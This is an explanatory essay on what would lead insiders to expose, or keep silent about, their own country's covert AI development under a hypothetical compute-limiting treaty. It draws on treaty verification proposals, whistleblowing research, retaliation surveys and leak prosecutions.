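# Motives and deterrents for insiders exposing their own country's covert AI program

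## Who would expose a covert AI program, and what would they expose?

If governments ever sign an agreement to limit advanced AI, they will want a way to catch a government that cheats. Several published designs for doing this rely partly on insiders, people whose work gives them knowledge of a program that outsiders lack. A covert program is AI development that a state hides because an agreement it has joined forbids or limits it. An insider would report the program to an inspectorate, the international body that checks compliance. Research on whistleblowers, spies, defectors and weapons scientists gives some idea of what would lead people to expose their own country's program and what would keep them silent.

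Suppose a researcher works at a state-backed data centre, and her country has joined a treaty that limits the size of training runs, the process that produces an AI model. The treaty caps each run at $10^{24}$ arithmetic operations (FLOP). While fixing a stalled job, she adds up the logs and gets $3 \times 10^{24}$, but her employer's declaration to the inspectorate lists only two small runs. When she asks her manager about the discrepancy, he doesn't deny it and tells her that the country's rival is cheating too, which she has no way to check.

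No such treaty exists. This cap comes from a draft agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025). (Artificial superintelligence, or ASI, is AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.) They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a halt to ASI development, and they concede that the political will for their agreement is lacking. So far, governments have only talked. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. An emergency mechanism for notifying each other of serious AI incidents was still not operating in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi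 meeting* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi then agreed in Shenzhen that humans must stay involved in military decisions, but the only public source for this is the US Treasury Secretary, and no written statement from the talks includes it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Trump also said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. None of this limits what either country may build, so everything known about how insiders would behave under a treaty comes from analogous cases.

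### How the proposals use insiders

One argument for relying on insiders is that the alternatives are weak. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today, though five years of serious effort might change that. A whistleblower program needs no new hardware, and Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, rate it highly feasible in under a year.

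In the fullest treatment, a RAND working paper titled *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six layers of verification: security features inside AI chips, network taps between chips, analog sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work. They argue that a full version of any one layer could verify compliance without the others. However, they caution that the effectiveness of whistleblower programs is unclear because it depends on the number and loyalty of accomplices.

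The chance that someone reports a violation depends heavily on both how many people know of it and how likely each of them is to report it. If $n$ people know and each independently has a chance $s$ of reporting, the chance that at least one reports is $1-(1-s)^n$. With $s$ at 1%, that chance is about 99% for a project of 500 people and 18% for a project of 20. With $s$ at 0.1%, those figures fall to 39% and 2%. They are only illustrative, because nobody has measured $s$ for a covert AI program and people's decisions to report aren't independent. Colleagues influence each other, and a state picks its secret staff for the same qualities.

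Openly run AI projects can involve hundreds of people or more. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, and those lists probably omit many of the people who build and maintain the data centres. A state hiding its program could instead use a small, watched group whose background, ties and conduct had been strictly vetted. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) likewise lists secrecy and a small organisation as the way to evade whistleblowers. Automation would shrink the group further. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. He still ranks whistleblowers as the top priority among his mechanisms against covert projects.

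A government could also stop its people from reaching the inspectorate. Encrypted messages are little use to someone who works under a camera or on a bugged laptop, so Baker and colleagues propose visits in person. The treaty would require a state to send relevant employees regularly to a building that the inspectors control, and every visit would last equally long so that nobody stood out. Inside, an inspector could ask an employee to read the declarations covering their own work and compare them with what they know. This is easier than deciding to inform on their country, because an engineer may know a fact that contradicts a declaration without knowing that any violation took place. Even so, the RAND paper concludes that a major effort at loyalty and compartmentation (limiting each person's knowledge of a secret project to what their work needs) might defeat every incentive it identifies.

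Article X of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues covers anyone who in good faith gives the coalition or a member state credible information about an actual, attempted or planned violation. This includes employees, contractors, officials and suppliers, and the protection extends to relatives and close associates whom the disclosure puts at risk. Member states must prevent retaliation, including dismissal, blacklisting, prosecution, imprisonment and violence. Non-disclosure agreements cannot be enforced against such reports. The inspectorate must run confidential reporting channels, with the option of anonymity, and members must offer whistleblowers and their families asylum, safe-conduct papers and secure transit. Scher and colleagues see this as filling a gap in nuclear arms control, where neither the Non-Proliferation Treaty nor the safeguards built on it would shield informants from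 their own governments. Whether Article X would protect anyone in a domestic court is a separate legal question. The draft omits payments to whistleblowers, which Scher and colleagues worry could look like paying citizens to defect, whereas Scher's later paper favours strong incentives and cites US rewards for securities whistleblowers as a model.

Other provisions in the same article undercut these promises. A challenge inspection, which is a visit to a suspected site at a day's notice, needs consensus in an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China. As written, either could block an inspection of itself. The inspectorate must also pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to both governments so that each can run its own verification. Article X forbids disclosing a whistleblower's identity unless strictly necessary, but a report from inside an eight-person project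 would have very few possible authors. An American or Chinese insider who read the draft closely would have good reason to hesitate.

### What an insider could reveal

Scher and colleagues expect reports of training runs that exceed the thresholds or escape monitoring, undeclared chip clusters, new chips diverted as they leave the factory, and prohibited research. The number of people who would know varies widely with the violation. For a hidden data centre, Baker and colleagues include the researchers, the officials who gave the order, builders, maintenance crews, guards, chip and energy suppliers, and the finance, procurement and legal staff who handle the paperwork. A false declaration about a known site needs fewer accomplices: the researchers on the job, the officials, and whoever fools the monitoring equipment.

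Research is the hardest part of a covert AI program to expose. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing capacity than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide, and he knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. An insider might be the only way to learn of such work, but only a handful of people might be able to report it.

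The strength of insiders' evidence also varies. The researcher in the example has a number and a log that contradict a declaration. An electrician who has noticed that a warehouse draws far too much power has only a suspicion, which might justify checking the site by satellite but probably not accusing a government.

### Whistleblower, leaker, spy, defector

People who give away an organisation's secrets go by several names, each implying a judgement. The name depends on who receives the information, why the person hands it over, and how the law treats the disclosure.

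| Label | Who receives the information | Motive the word implies | Usual legal position at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower | Someone able to act on it, inside or outside the organisation | To stop wrongdoing | Lawful through approved channels; often a crime outside them if the material is secret |
| Leaker | The press or the public | To inform people, though grudges and policy fights also produce leaks | Unauthorised by definition, often a crime |
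| Spy | A foreign state, in secret | Money, belief, pressure or resentment | A serious crime |
| Defector | The state the person moves to | Escape, or a change of allegiance | Varies for the departure; handing over secrets is usually a crime |

The same insider can be called a whistleblower, a spy, a leaker and a defector without any change in her motive. Suppose the researcher takes the log to the inspectorate's office. She is a whistleblower, because she is reporting a violation to the body that her country agreed should hear about violations. The inspectorate then forwards the log to the rival government, as the draft requires, and a prosecutor at home regards her as a spy because she put a secret document in foreign hands. If she also gives a copy to a newspaper, she is a leaker, and if she accepts asylum, she is a defector. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), a paper on personnel security, describes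 the archetypal covert insider as a spy inside a government who secretly acts for a hostile state. A security officer who thinks in those terms will consider who received the log before considering why she disclosed it.

Treaty designers also disagree about how to classify whistleblowers. Scher and Thiergart group spies, accidental leaks, whistleblowers and official interviews as human intelligence. Wasil and colleagues class whistleblowers with satellites, as methods that one state can use on another without its consent. Baker and colleagues separate whistleblower programs from intelligence work because states may see a formal program as legitimate and so agree to help it run, for instance by letting staff talk privately with inspectors. That distinction seems better for a treaty, but it makes the researcher's standing depend on whether her government still honours the channel it agreed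 to, which she doesn't control.

### An account of the choice

What the researcher has to weigh fits in one line. She speaks if

$$pB + R + C > L + qP$$

where $B$ is the good she expects exposure to do and $p$ is the chance that someone believes her and acts. $R$ is any reward, and $C$ the relief of conscience. On the other side, $L$ stands for the losses she is sure of, such as her work and her friends there, $q$ for the chance that her government identifies her, and $P$ for the penalty if it does. This is a bookkeeping device, not a measured law. The terms share no unit and hardly anyone would sit down and calculate them. Its use is in sorting out which term a given protection or counter-measure changes.

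Anonymous channels lower $q$. Asylum lowers $P$, but an insider who has to take it up also faces the hardship of exile. The ban on retaliation lowers $L$ and $P$ only if the insider expects the government to obey it while already breaking another clause of the treaty. Compartmentation lowers $p$, because a fragment of the story is less convincing, and raises $q$, because fewer people could have told it.

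Her manager's remark bears on $B$. He is making the race argument, that one's own side must build a dangerous technology because a rival will build it anyway. If she believes him, exposure might stop her own country's program and leave the rival's running. She could reasonably think that worse than silence. $B$ would then be negative, and a better chance of being heard would make speaking less appealing.

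Some evidence suggests that these are the right terms. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines cases from 1978 to 2020 and finds an apparently moral motive in at least 87% of them. Money was a factor in 27%, although rewards were rarely offered. Fear of retaliation, social pressure and doubt that anyone would act each discouraged whistleblowers in 40 to 80% of cases, and employers or others retaliated in 57 to 67%. The sample comes from lists of famous whistleblowers, most of them American, all of whom reported. It therefore provides little evidence of how many people weighed the same considerations and kept quiet, and it is a distant analogy for someone informing an international body about her own state.

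Scher and colleagues' hope rests mainly on $B$. Their notes on Article X suggest that people involved in secret violations may be concerned about the danger from ASI, so a treaty that reduces the risks and personal sacrifices of reporting could lead them to speak out. The usefulness of the whistleblower clauses depends heavily on this premise about human behaviour.

Such fear is fairly common in the field. The same paper cites a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task. For someone who believes that, $B$ is so large that almost any $p$ ought to be enough. Yet the paper's examples include people who share the fear and still build the technology. Elon Musk has called AI a fundamental risk to civilisation and has indicated that he takes part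 in the race because it would happen without him. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25%. Both men work in the open with no treaty to break, so they are weak evidence about how a junior researcher in a secret laboratory would act. They still show that fear of AI need not stop a person from building it.

The state would choose a covert program's staff, so they would not be a random sample of conference attendees either. The researchers most afraid of ASI would be among the most likely to refuse the job or fail the vetting. The premise holds only if the program still includes someone who is more afraid of ASI than of a rival getting it first.

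## Who reports wrongdoing at work, and who stays silent?

An insider who fears ASI more than she fears the rival may still not report her country's program, just as many people who see wrongdoing in ordinary jobs never report it. Psychologists and management researchers have spent some forty years studying why some people in audit firms, hospitals, military academies and government offices report wrongdoing and others keep quiet. Their research is the largest body of evidence on the question, but it is a fairly distant analogy for a secret state program, because most of the wrongdoing is fraud or waste and people who report it rarely risk prison.

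### The steps before a report

The standard model of whistleblowing comes from Near and Miceli (1985), in *Organizational dissidence*. They count only reports to someone who may be able to act on them, which excludes complaints to a spouse. Their model has four stages: a member comes to believe that the organisation is doing something wrong, she decides whether to report it, the organisation responds to the report, and it responds to her. Later researchers divided the member's part into finer steps. They took one of these, feeling personally responsible, from experiments on why bystanders fail to help in emergencies.

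The researcher whose logs add up to $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP first has to notice the problem, which she did only because a job stalled and she was the one who fixed it. She then has to judge that it is wrongdoing rather than a clerical error or an exception that someone above her has approved. She also has to feel responsible for reporting it, which is harder if thirty colleagues can read the same logs and none of them has said anything. Then she weighs the chance that a report will change anything against what she could lose by making it. Finally, she needs a reporting channel that she knows about and can reach.

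The inequality $pB + R + C > L + qP$ describes only the weighing, and many people never reach that step. If $a_1$ to $a_5$ are her chances of getting past each of the five steps, given that she got past the ones before, her overall chance of reporting is

$$s = a_1 a_2 a_3 a_4 a_5$$

If each step has an 80% chance of happening, $s$ is about 33%. If compartmentation cuts the chance of noticing to 10% and changes nothing else, $s$ drops to about 4%, however strongly she feels about the treaty. These numbers are made up, and nobody has measured the steps separately. A government that wants silence can therefore get it by making just one step unlikely.

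### Who reports, and whom

*Whistleblowing in Organizations* (Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran, 2005), the best-known meta-analysis on the subject, combined 193 correlations from 26 samples with 18,781 people in total. Its main finding was that personal traits, features of the workplace and features of the wrongdoing were all more strongly linked to people's stated intention to report than to actual reporting. This is awkward for the field because most researchers measure intentions. Real whistleblowers are hard to find, and companies are reluctant to help researchers look for them.

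*Intention without action?* (Oelrich, 2021) summarizes the pooled data, which showed that women and longer-serving staff were more likely to have actually reported something. Older people were more likely to say they would report, but there were too few studies to check whether they did. But when Oelrich surveyed 1,416 company employees in China, Germany and Russia, sex, rank and length of service had no detectable effect on what people did about real cases of suspected fraud or corruption. Reporting was associated with whether the company had a compliance officer, a code of conduct, training and sanctions for misconduct. A government trying to select people who would stay silent would probably learn very little from their age or seniority.

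The relationship between the observer and the wrongdoer seems to matter more. Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran were surprised to find that people were more willing to report someone close to them. Batolas, Perkovic and Mitkidis (2022) re-examined this in *Psychological and Hierarchical Closeness as Opposing Factors in Whistleblowing*, a newer but smaller meta-analysis of 22 experiments with 4,316 participants. They suspected that "close" combined friendship and similar rank, so they analyzed the two separately.

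People were less inclined to report a wrongdoer they were personally close to (Cohen's $d = -0.46$, 95% confidence interval $-0.64$ to $-0.27$). Cohen's $d$ is the difference between two group averages divided by the spread of individual answers. If answers follow a bell curve, this result means that about 68% of people asked about someone distant were more inclined to report than the average person asked about a friend. Closeness in rank increased the intention to report ($d = 0.34$, 0.23 to 0.46), so people were more inclined to report a peer than a boss.

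Some of the individual experiments resemble a state program more closely than the averages do. Cadets at the US Air Force Academy read about a fellow cadet who had broken the ethics code, and friendship lowered their willingness to report ($d = -0.63$). The effect at the Philippine Military Academy was $d = -1.34$, the largest in the set. In a Chinese experiment, software engineers knew that a project was failing, and the team leader asked everyone to hide this from senior management. Personal closeness lowered their willingness to report ($d = -0.61$).

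In a covert AI program, someone with authority ordered the violation, so the person who broke the rules is a superior. If the group is also small and has worked together for years, that superior may well be a friend. Batolas and colleagues leave the combination of friendship and rank to future research, but their results on each suggest that a superior one likes is among the hardest people to report. All 22 experiments measured intentions, though, and the friendship results varied a lot between experiments.

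### What people say they would do

In *To defy or not to defy*, Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and Van Lange (2012) tested how far intentions can be trusted. One at a time, 149 students at the VU University in Amsterdam met a stern, formally dressed experimenter, who asked for the names of a few fellow students. He then described a study in Rome in which he and a colleague had isolated six people from all sight and sound. All six panicked, and some hallucinated. Two asked to stop, but the researchers carried on because stopping would have spoiled the data. He said he now wanted to repeat the study in Amsterdam on young people, whose brains might be more sensitive.

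The student had to write a message persuading the friends they had just named to take part. The message had to be enthusiastic, use at least two words from a list that included "exciting" and "superb", and leave out the bad effects. The experimenter said that a university research committee was still deciding whether to approve the study and wanted students' opinions. He left the student alone for three minutes to think, then moved them to a second room with a computer, a stack of committee forms and a mailbox, and left again for seven minutes. A student who thought the study unethical could tick a box on a form and put it in the mailbox anonymously.

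Of the 149 students, 114 (76.5%) wrote the message and reported nothing, 21 (14.1%) refused to write it, and 14 (9.4%) reported the study to the committee. Bocchiaro and colleagues also described the study in detail to a separate group of 138 students from the same university and asked what they would do. Only 3.6% thought they would obey, while 31.9% said they would refuse and 64.5% said they would report it. They expected only 37.3% of average students to report it, which was still about four times the actual share.

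The experiment was small, with only 14 reporters, so the true share could be anywhere from about 6% to 15%. The share in a covert program could be higher or lower. Reporting should have been easier for the students than it would be for the researcher, because they risked nothing, the channel was anonymous and the form was in the room with them. But they had only ten minutes alone to think, and she might have months.

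Nine of the 14 reporters wrote the message first and then reported the study anonymously, so a person can obey an order and also report it. An engineer who keeps the training run going might still tell an inspector about it. The students who refused to write the message mostly seemed to stop there. They avoided conversation and took little interest in the forms, and Bocchiaro and colleagues suggest that it may not have occurred to them that they could do more. The equivalent in a covert program would be someone who asks for a transfer without ever saying why.

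Personality did not explain much either. The three groups had similar scores on all six traits that the researchers measured, although 14 people are too few to rule out a moderate difference.

Oelrich's survey allows a similar comparison outside the laboratory. He asked employees who had suspected a serious economic crime at work whether they had reported it, and asked everyone else how likely they would be to report one. On a scale from 1 (no, or very unlikely) to 5 (yes, or very likely), the first group averaged 2.70 and the second 3.35. Since the first group could answer only yes or no, its average implies that about 43% of its 233 members had reported. Actual reporting again fell short of what people predicted, but the gap looks much smaller than in Amsterdam, so survey answers cannot all be corrected by the same amount.

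This matters for anyone who plans to ask AI workers whether they would report a treaty violation. Suppose eight people run a hidden project and each decides independently whether to report it. If 64.5% of such people would report, exposure is practically certain. If 9.4% would, the chance that at least one reports is 55%, so a planner who relied on the survey figure of 64.5% would overestimate the chance of exposure.

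Oelrich argues that intention surveys can still help identify which factors matter, as long as nobody takes the effect sizes literally. That seems roughly right to me as a default, for example when comparing two reporting channels, but the largest study of real decisions gives some reason to doubt even this limited use.

### What federal employees did

*The power of moral concerns in predicting whistleblowing decisions* (Dungan, Young and Waytz, 2019) uses a 2010 survey of federal employees by the Merit Systems Protection Board, the US agency that guards fair treatment in the civil service. Of the 71,970 employees invited, 42,020 answered. About one in ten had personally seen illegal or wasteful activity at their agency in the past year. Fewer than half of these 3,770 people (1,764) had reported it in Near and Miceli's sense, by telling someone able to act on it. Another 1,312 had told nobody,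 and most of the rest had told only friends, family or co-workers.

Dungan and colleagues grouped the survey questions into 14 factors and tested which were associated with reporting when the others were held constant. For people who had seen wrongdoing, the researchers ran this test twice, once on whether people said they would report in future and once on whether they had reported. An odds ratio above 1 means that people who scored a point higher on that factor were more likely to have reported.

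| Factor | Link with saying they would report | Odds of having reported, per extra point |
|---|---|---|
| Concern for others and for society | More likely | 1.32 |
| Knowing what the watchdog agencies do | More likely | 1.16 |
| Seeing the employer as fair | No clear link | 1.13 |
| Fear of reprisal | Less likely | 1.00 |
| Loyalty to colleagues and the agency | Less likely | 0.88 |
| Wanting anonymity and protection | No clear link | 0.85 |
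| Doubts about the proof or seriousness | No clear link | 0.83 |

Concern for others had the strongest link with reporting, though a modest one. Leaving aside those who told only friends or colleagues, about 57% of the people who saw wrongdoing reported it. With one more point of concern on a five-point scale, that would rise to about 64%. Loyalty had a weaker effect, which became marginal once Dungan and colleagues accounted for how often the wrongdoing happened and how much money it cost. People answered after the event, so some who had reported may have described themselves as public-spirited because they had reported.

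Doubt about whether wrongdoing has occurred is the factor a covert program could most easily exploit. Such doubt had no clear link with whether people said they would report, but people who had it in a real case were more likely to stay silent. Compartmentation produces this kind of doubt, because an engineer who sees one log and no declaration can't be sure that anything is wrong.

The studies disagree about fear. Among the federal employees, fear of reprisal lowered the stated intention to report but had no link with actual reporting. In Oelrich's sample, it was also associated with silence in real cases. The two surveys measured fear differently. The federal questions covered promotions, bonuses, training and appraisals. Oelrich asked about bad consequences at work, but also whether people feared that nobody would investigate properly and doubted that their identity would stay confidential.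 In the terms of the inequality, his scale combines the penalty $P$, the chance of identification $q$ and the chance $p$ that anyone acts. Neither survey covered penalties as severe as prison.

Oelrich also concludes that people underestimate how much fear will affect them, because its effect was four times larger in real cases ($-0.32$) than in imagined ones ($-0.08$). Part of this gap probably comes from his scoring, which counted a real "no" as 1 and a real "yes" as 5. That spreads the answers out and makes any effect look bigger. When he compared real decisions only with people who had answered "very likely" or "very unlikely", the effects were $-0.40$ and $-0.35$, too close to tell apart. The difference returned when he grouped the answers more loosely.

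### Why people go to the boss first

Of the 1,764 federal employees who reported wrongdoing, 1,405 told only people inside their agency, such as a supervisor or the agency's inspector general (its internal watchdog). Another 272 told people both inside and outside the agency. The other 87, or about 5%, told only outsiders, such as Congress, the police, a union or the press.

Employees have ordinary reasons to report wrongdoing internally before going outside. They already talk to their supervisor, the problem may turn out to be a mistake, and a quiet correction hurts fewer people. Going outside also feels more like betrayal. The law sometimes encourages the same order. EU rules dating from 2019 require organisations with at least 50 employees to have an internal reporting channel, according to IZA World of Labor, an online reference work on labour economics.

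People who reported externally didn't differ clearly from the others in their moral concerns or in how much they valued pay and perks. They tended to see their agency as less fair, and said it had taught them less about how to report. This suggests that people mostly report externally when they have stopped trusting internal channels. That would fit the 272 people who used both routes, although the survey doesn't record which they tried first.

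When the organisation's leaders ordered the wrongdoing, the usual order of reporting inside before going outside becomes dangerous. The researcher has in effect already reported inside, by asking her manager about the discrepancy. She learned that he wouldn't fix it, but she also revealed that she had noticed, so he will know whom to suspect if the log later reaches the inspectorate. Asking a manager first serves an employee well in a normal workplace, but here it has raised $q$ before she has decided anything.

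If the state gave the order, going over the manager's head may not help either, because the ministry, the inspector general and the police may all answer to the people who approved the program. But one ministry might hide a program from the rest of the government, and then a report to a legislator or a rival ministry could end it without anyone abroad hearing about it. If the whole leadership is involved, only the press or people outside the country can act.

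The federal survey offers almost no evidence on that choice. Every outside recipient it named, from the Government Accountability Office to advocacy groups, was one that an American could approach without dealing with a foreign or international body. Only about a fifth of the people who reported wrongdoing went to any of these outside recipients.

The Amsterdam experiment comes a little closer because it had two authorities: an experimenter who asked for something wrong and a committee that invited reports about it. Students who obeyed said the experimenter expected it of them, while those who defied him cited their principles or their friends. Bocchiaro and colleagues conclude that the real choice in such a situation is which authority to obey. An inspectorate would give insiders a second authority of this kind, and the compulsory visits that Baker and colleagues propose would give them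 a ready way to report, as the form and mailbox did for the students. However, the experimenter and the committee belonged to the same university, and no student had to think about helping a foreign power.

Concern for others, the strongest predictor of reporting in the federal data, may not predict it in a secret AI program either. Dungan and colleagues measured it with statements about making a difference in society and valuing public service, including one about making sacrifices for the good of the agency. These values favour reporting when an official sees colleagues wasting public money, but in a secret AI program they could lead anyone who accepts the race argument to stay silent.

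## How are people punished for speaking, and does fear of it silence others?

An insider who rejects the race argument and thinks she should report her country's program still has to consider what will happen to her. In several large workplace surveys, a third to a half of the people who reported wrongdoing said they were punished or threatened for it, and a state protecting a secret can punish people far more severely than an employer can. But many witnesses who stayed silent say they expected nobody to act on a report. Fear therefore explains only part of the silence in ordinary jobs, though it would probably explain more of it in a covert AI program.

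### How often reporters suffer

The longest record comes from the Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB), whose 2010 survey Dungan and colleagues analysed. It has repeatedly asked federal employees whose identity came out after they reported wrongdoing whether management punished or threatened them. About one in five said yes in 1980 (*Blowing the Whistle in the Federal Government*, 1984), 24% in 1983 and 37% in 1992 (*Whistleblowing in the Federal Government*, 1993), and 36% in 2010 (*Blowing The Whistle*, 2011). US law has banned such reprisals since 1978 and Congress strengthened the ban in 1989, so legal protection doesn't seem to have brought the rate down.

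Most of the punishment was petty. Of the roughly 400 people who described reprisals in a 2010 survey, 64% said that colleagues or managers shunned them, 54% reported verbal harassment and 50% a poor appraisal. About 15% reported suspension and 9% dismissal. The US Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB) found the dismissals odd because the survey went only to current employees, so anyone who reported being dismissed must have returned to government work. The survey missed people who lost their government jobs for good, so it probably understates the worst outcomes.

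Surveys elsewhere give higher figures. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative's *The Global Business Ethics Survey* (2023) surveyed 75,495 employees in 42 countries online between August 2022 and January 2023. The global median rate of retaliation against those who had reported misconduct was 46%. IBAC, the anti-corruption commission of the Australian state of Victoria, describes research in which people who reported wrongdoing said that managers or colleagues treated them badly in 41% of cases. They suffered some negative repercussion in 81% of cases.

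These rates differ largely because they measure different things:

| People counted | What counts as retaliation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All US federal employees surveyed, 2010 | A reprisal or threat against them personally in the past year | About 1% |
| All US federal employees surveyed, 2010 | Any reprisal for whistleblowing that they perceived | 8% |
| US federal reporters whose identity came out, 2010 | A reprisal or threat by management in the past year | 36% |
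| Employees in 42 countries who reported misconduct, 2022–23 | Retaliation after some or all of their reports | 46% |
| Australian reporters | Bad treatment by managers or colleagues | 41% |
| Australian reporters | Any negative repercussion, including stress | 81% |

The top three rows describe the same workforce in the same year, and a newspaper could report any of them as the rate of retaliation. The 8% comes from Whistleblowers Blog's *Growing number of federal employees report an increase in discrimination*, which also gives 14% for 2016. The most useful rate for an insider would cover everyone who reported wrongdoing, whether or not they were identified. In 2010, only 42.5% of federal employees who reported wrongdoing said they were identified. If managers punished none of the others, the rate for everyone who reported was about $0.425 \times 0.36$, or 15%.

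Sampling can affect the rates too. In *Clean as a whistle*, an account of the Australian project, Brown (2019) warns that most of the 46 participating organisations were already committed to handling whistleblowers well. Rates can also change a lot within one series. In the Ethics & Compliance Initiative's *Global Workplace Survey* (2018), the US rate rose from 22% in 2013 to 44%, and it's hard to know how much of the increase came from a change in managers' behaviour.

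Some of the variation in retaliation rates is real. In *Empirical research on the whistleblowing process in Denmark, England, Ireland and Norway*, Trygstad (2024) asked workers in all four countries the same questions and found that retaliation was most common in Denmark and least common in Norway, with a gap of 17 percentage points. Haugen, in *Smothered paradoxes swamped procedures*, credits Norway's low rate partly to the Nordic labour-market model, but Denmark has that model too. Unlike Norway, Denmark had no general whistleblowing law at the time. Norwegian workers also often take their concerns to a shop steward or safety representative, who has some independence from management. A covert program would have nobody with that independence on site unless the treaty put inspectors there.

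### Who suffers most

Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran concluded from a meta-analysis that the setting, including whether managers support people who speak up, predicts retaliation better than the reporter's personal traits do. Skivenes and Trygstad (2017) similarly concluded in *Explaining whistle blowing processes in the Norwegian labour market*, based on a survey of 6,000 employees, that workers' individual resources made little difference to whether they reported and how others reacted. Their position and the institutions around them mattered more.

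Reporting outside the organisation makes retaliation worse. In 1998 the management researchers Terry Morehead Dworkin and Melissa Baucus compared 33 legal cases of American whistleblowers whose employers had wrongfully fired them. Those who had reported externally suffered more extensive retaliation than those who had reported internally. All 33 had lost their jobs, so the comparison is weak evidence of how often people who report externally face retaliation. The sociologists Joyce Rothschild and Terance Miethe, who studied American whistleblowers in the 1990s, found that retaliation was most certain and most severe when the wrongdoing was systemic, part of how the organisation regularly made its money.

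Covert AI development has most of these features. The violation is the purpose of the program, senior people ordered it, and the report goes to a foreign or international body. A manager who sided with the researcher would be admitting that the program exists.

A government might still hesitate to punish her openly, because putting her on trial for revealing a secret training run would come close to confirming that the run took place. It could instead revoke her clearance on other grounds, transfer her to a remote site, or detain her without announcing it. An inspectorate watching for retaliation could miss all of these.

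### What a state can do

Losing a security clearance can end a career without a trial. A specialist in secret work can't do the job she trained for without a clearance, whereas a researcher fired by an AI company can usually look for work at a competitor. Thomas Drake, a senior official at the US National Security Agency (NSA), took his concerns about a surveillance program to the Pentagon's inspector general and to congressional staff before he spoke to a newspaper reporter. Prosecutors charged him under the Espionage Act in 2010, then dropped those charges in June 2011 when he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour. He never went to prison, but his intelligence career was over and he took a job in an Apple store.

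Prison terms for leaking vary. Reality Winner, an NSA contractor, sent a news site one classified report on Russian interference in the 2016 election and received 63 months in August 2018. Daniel Hale, a former intelligence analyst who gave a reporter documents about drone strikes, received 45 months in July 2021. Asif Rahman, a CIA analyst who leaked documents about Israel's plans to strike Iran, received 37 months in June 2025.

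Larger disclosures have brought much longer terms. Jack Teixeira, an Air National Guardsman who shared hundreds of documents in online chat groups, received 15 years in November 2024. Joshua Schulte, who gave WikiLeaks a huge collection of CIA hacking tools, received 40 years in February 2024, though that sentence also covered images of child sexual abuse. Chelsea Manning, who gave WikiLeaks some 700,000 documents, received 35 years in August 2013 but was released after about seven years in custody because President Obama commuted her sentence.

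The researcher's case, which involves a single training log, looks more like Winner's than Teixeira's. But if prosecutors treated her as a spy because the log had reached the rival government, she could face a life sentence. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947* (Herbig, 2017), a Defense Department study of 209 offenders, finds that US authorities increasingly treat leaks as a form of espionage. It also finds that the 67 offenders who began after 1990 generally received shorter prison sentences than earlier groups.

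Exile is the main way to avoid such a sentence. Edward Snowden gave journalists a large collection of NSA documents in 2013, has lived in Russia since that June, and became a Russian citizen in 2022. A government can still pressure an exile through relatives who stay behind. It can question them, take away their passports or get them fired, and in China and other authoritarian states, penalties can extend to far more of the family. Article X would protect relatives only if their government obeyed it.

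### Why the chance of getting caught matters more than the sentence

Daniel Nagin, who has reviewed decades of research on deterrence, concludes that the certainty of getting caught deters crime much more consistently than the severity of the sentence. Adding years to an already long sentence seems to deter very few extra people. The inequality from the first section doesn't include this difference. Its expected penalty is $qP$, so doubling the chance of identification, $q$, deters as much as doubling the punishment, $P$.

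One explanation is that people dread each further year in prison less than the first. Suppose, for illustration, that the deterrent effect is $q\sqrt{P}$ instead of $qP$, where $q$ is the chance of identification and $P$ is the length of the sentence. Raising the sentence from 5 years to 20 would double the deterrent, while raising the chance of identification from 10% to 40% would quadruple it. Another explanation is that many offenders don't know what the sentence is, or don't think that far ahead.

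The finding comes mostly from research on ordinary crime and applies only partly to insiders. An engineer with a security clearance signs papers that spell out the penalties, so he or she is more likely to know them. The research also compares longer with shorter sentences, which doesn't imply that people would respond to life imprisonment as they would to losing a bonus. In *Why Spy Now?*, an article in a CIA journal, Wilder (2017) argues that some leakers with immature personalities act without considering the consequences. She was writing about self-serving spies, though, and an engineer who spends months deciding whether to report a treaty violation is probably weighing both the risk of punishment and its severity.

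For a typical leak in Washington, $q$ is low. Wilder summarises a 2013 article in the *Harvard Law Review* that argues senior officials choose lax enforcement because leaks are useful to them. A reply in the same journal blamed legal, technical and political constraints instead. Neither reason for lax enforcement would protect a junior engineer in a covert program, whose disclosure would be of no use to the officials running it.

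$q$ rises sharply when the group is small and monitored. If 500 people could have written a report and investigators have no other clue, each has a 0.2% chance of being the author. With eight people, the chance is 12.5% each, and investigators can easily check the phones, printers and movements of all eight. In Winner's case, an audit found that six people had printed the report she leaked, and that one of them had exchanged emails with the news site from a work computer. The FBI arrested her two days before the story appeared.

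The state may not need to find out who made the report. It could remove all eight, or interrogate them until one confesses. The researcher would then have to expect her report to bring punishment on seven colleagues, some of them friends, which adds to the losses in $L$. Deterrence also depends on the risk she perceives, so a government can get much of the deterrent effect of reading every message by persuading its staff that it does.

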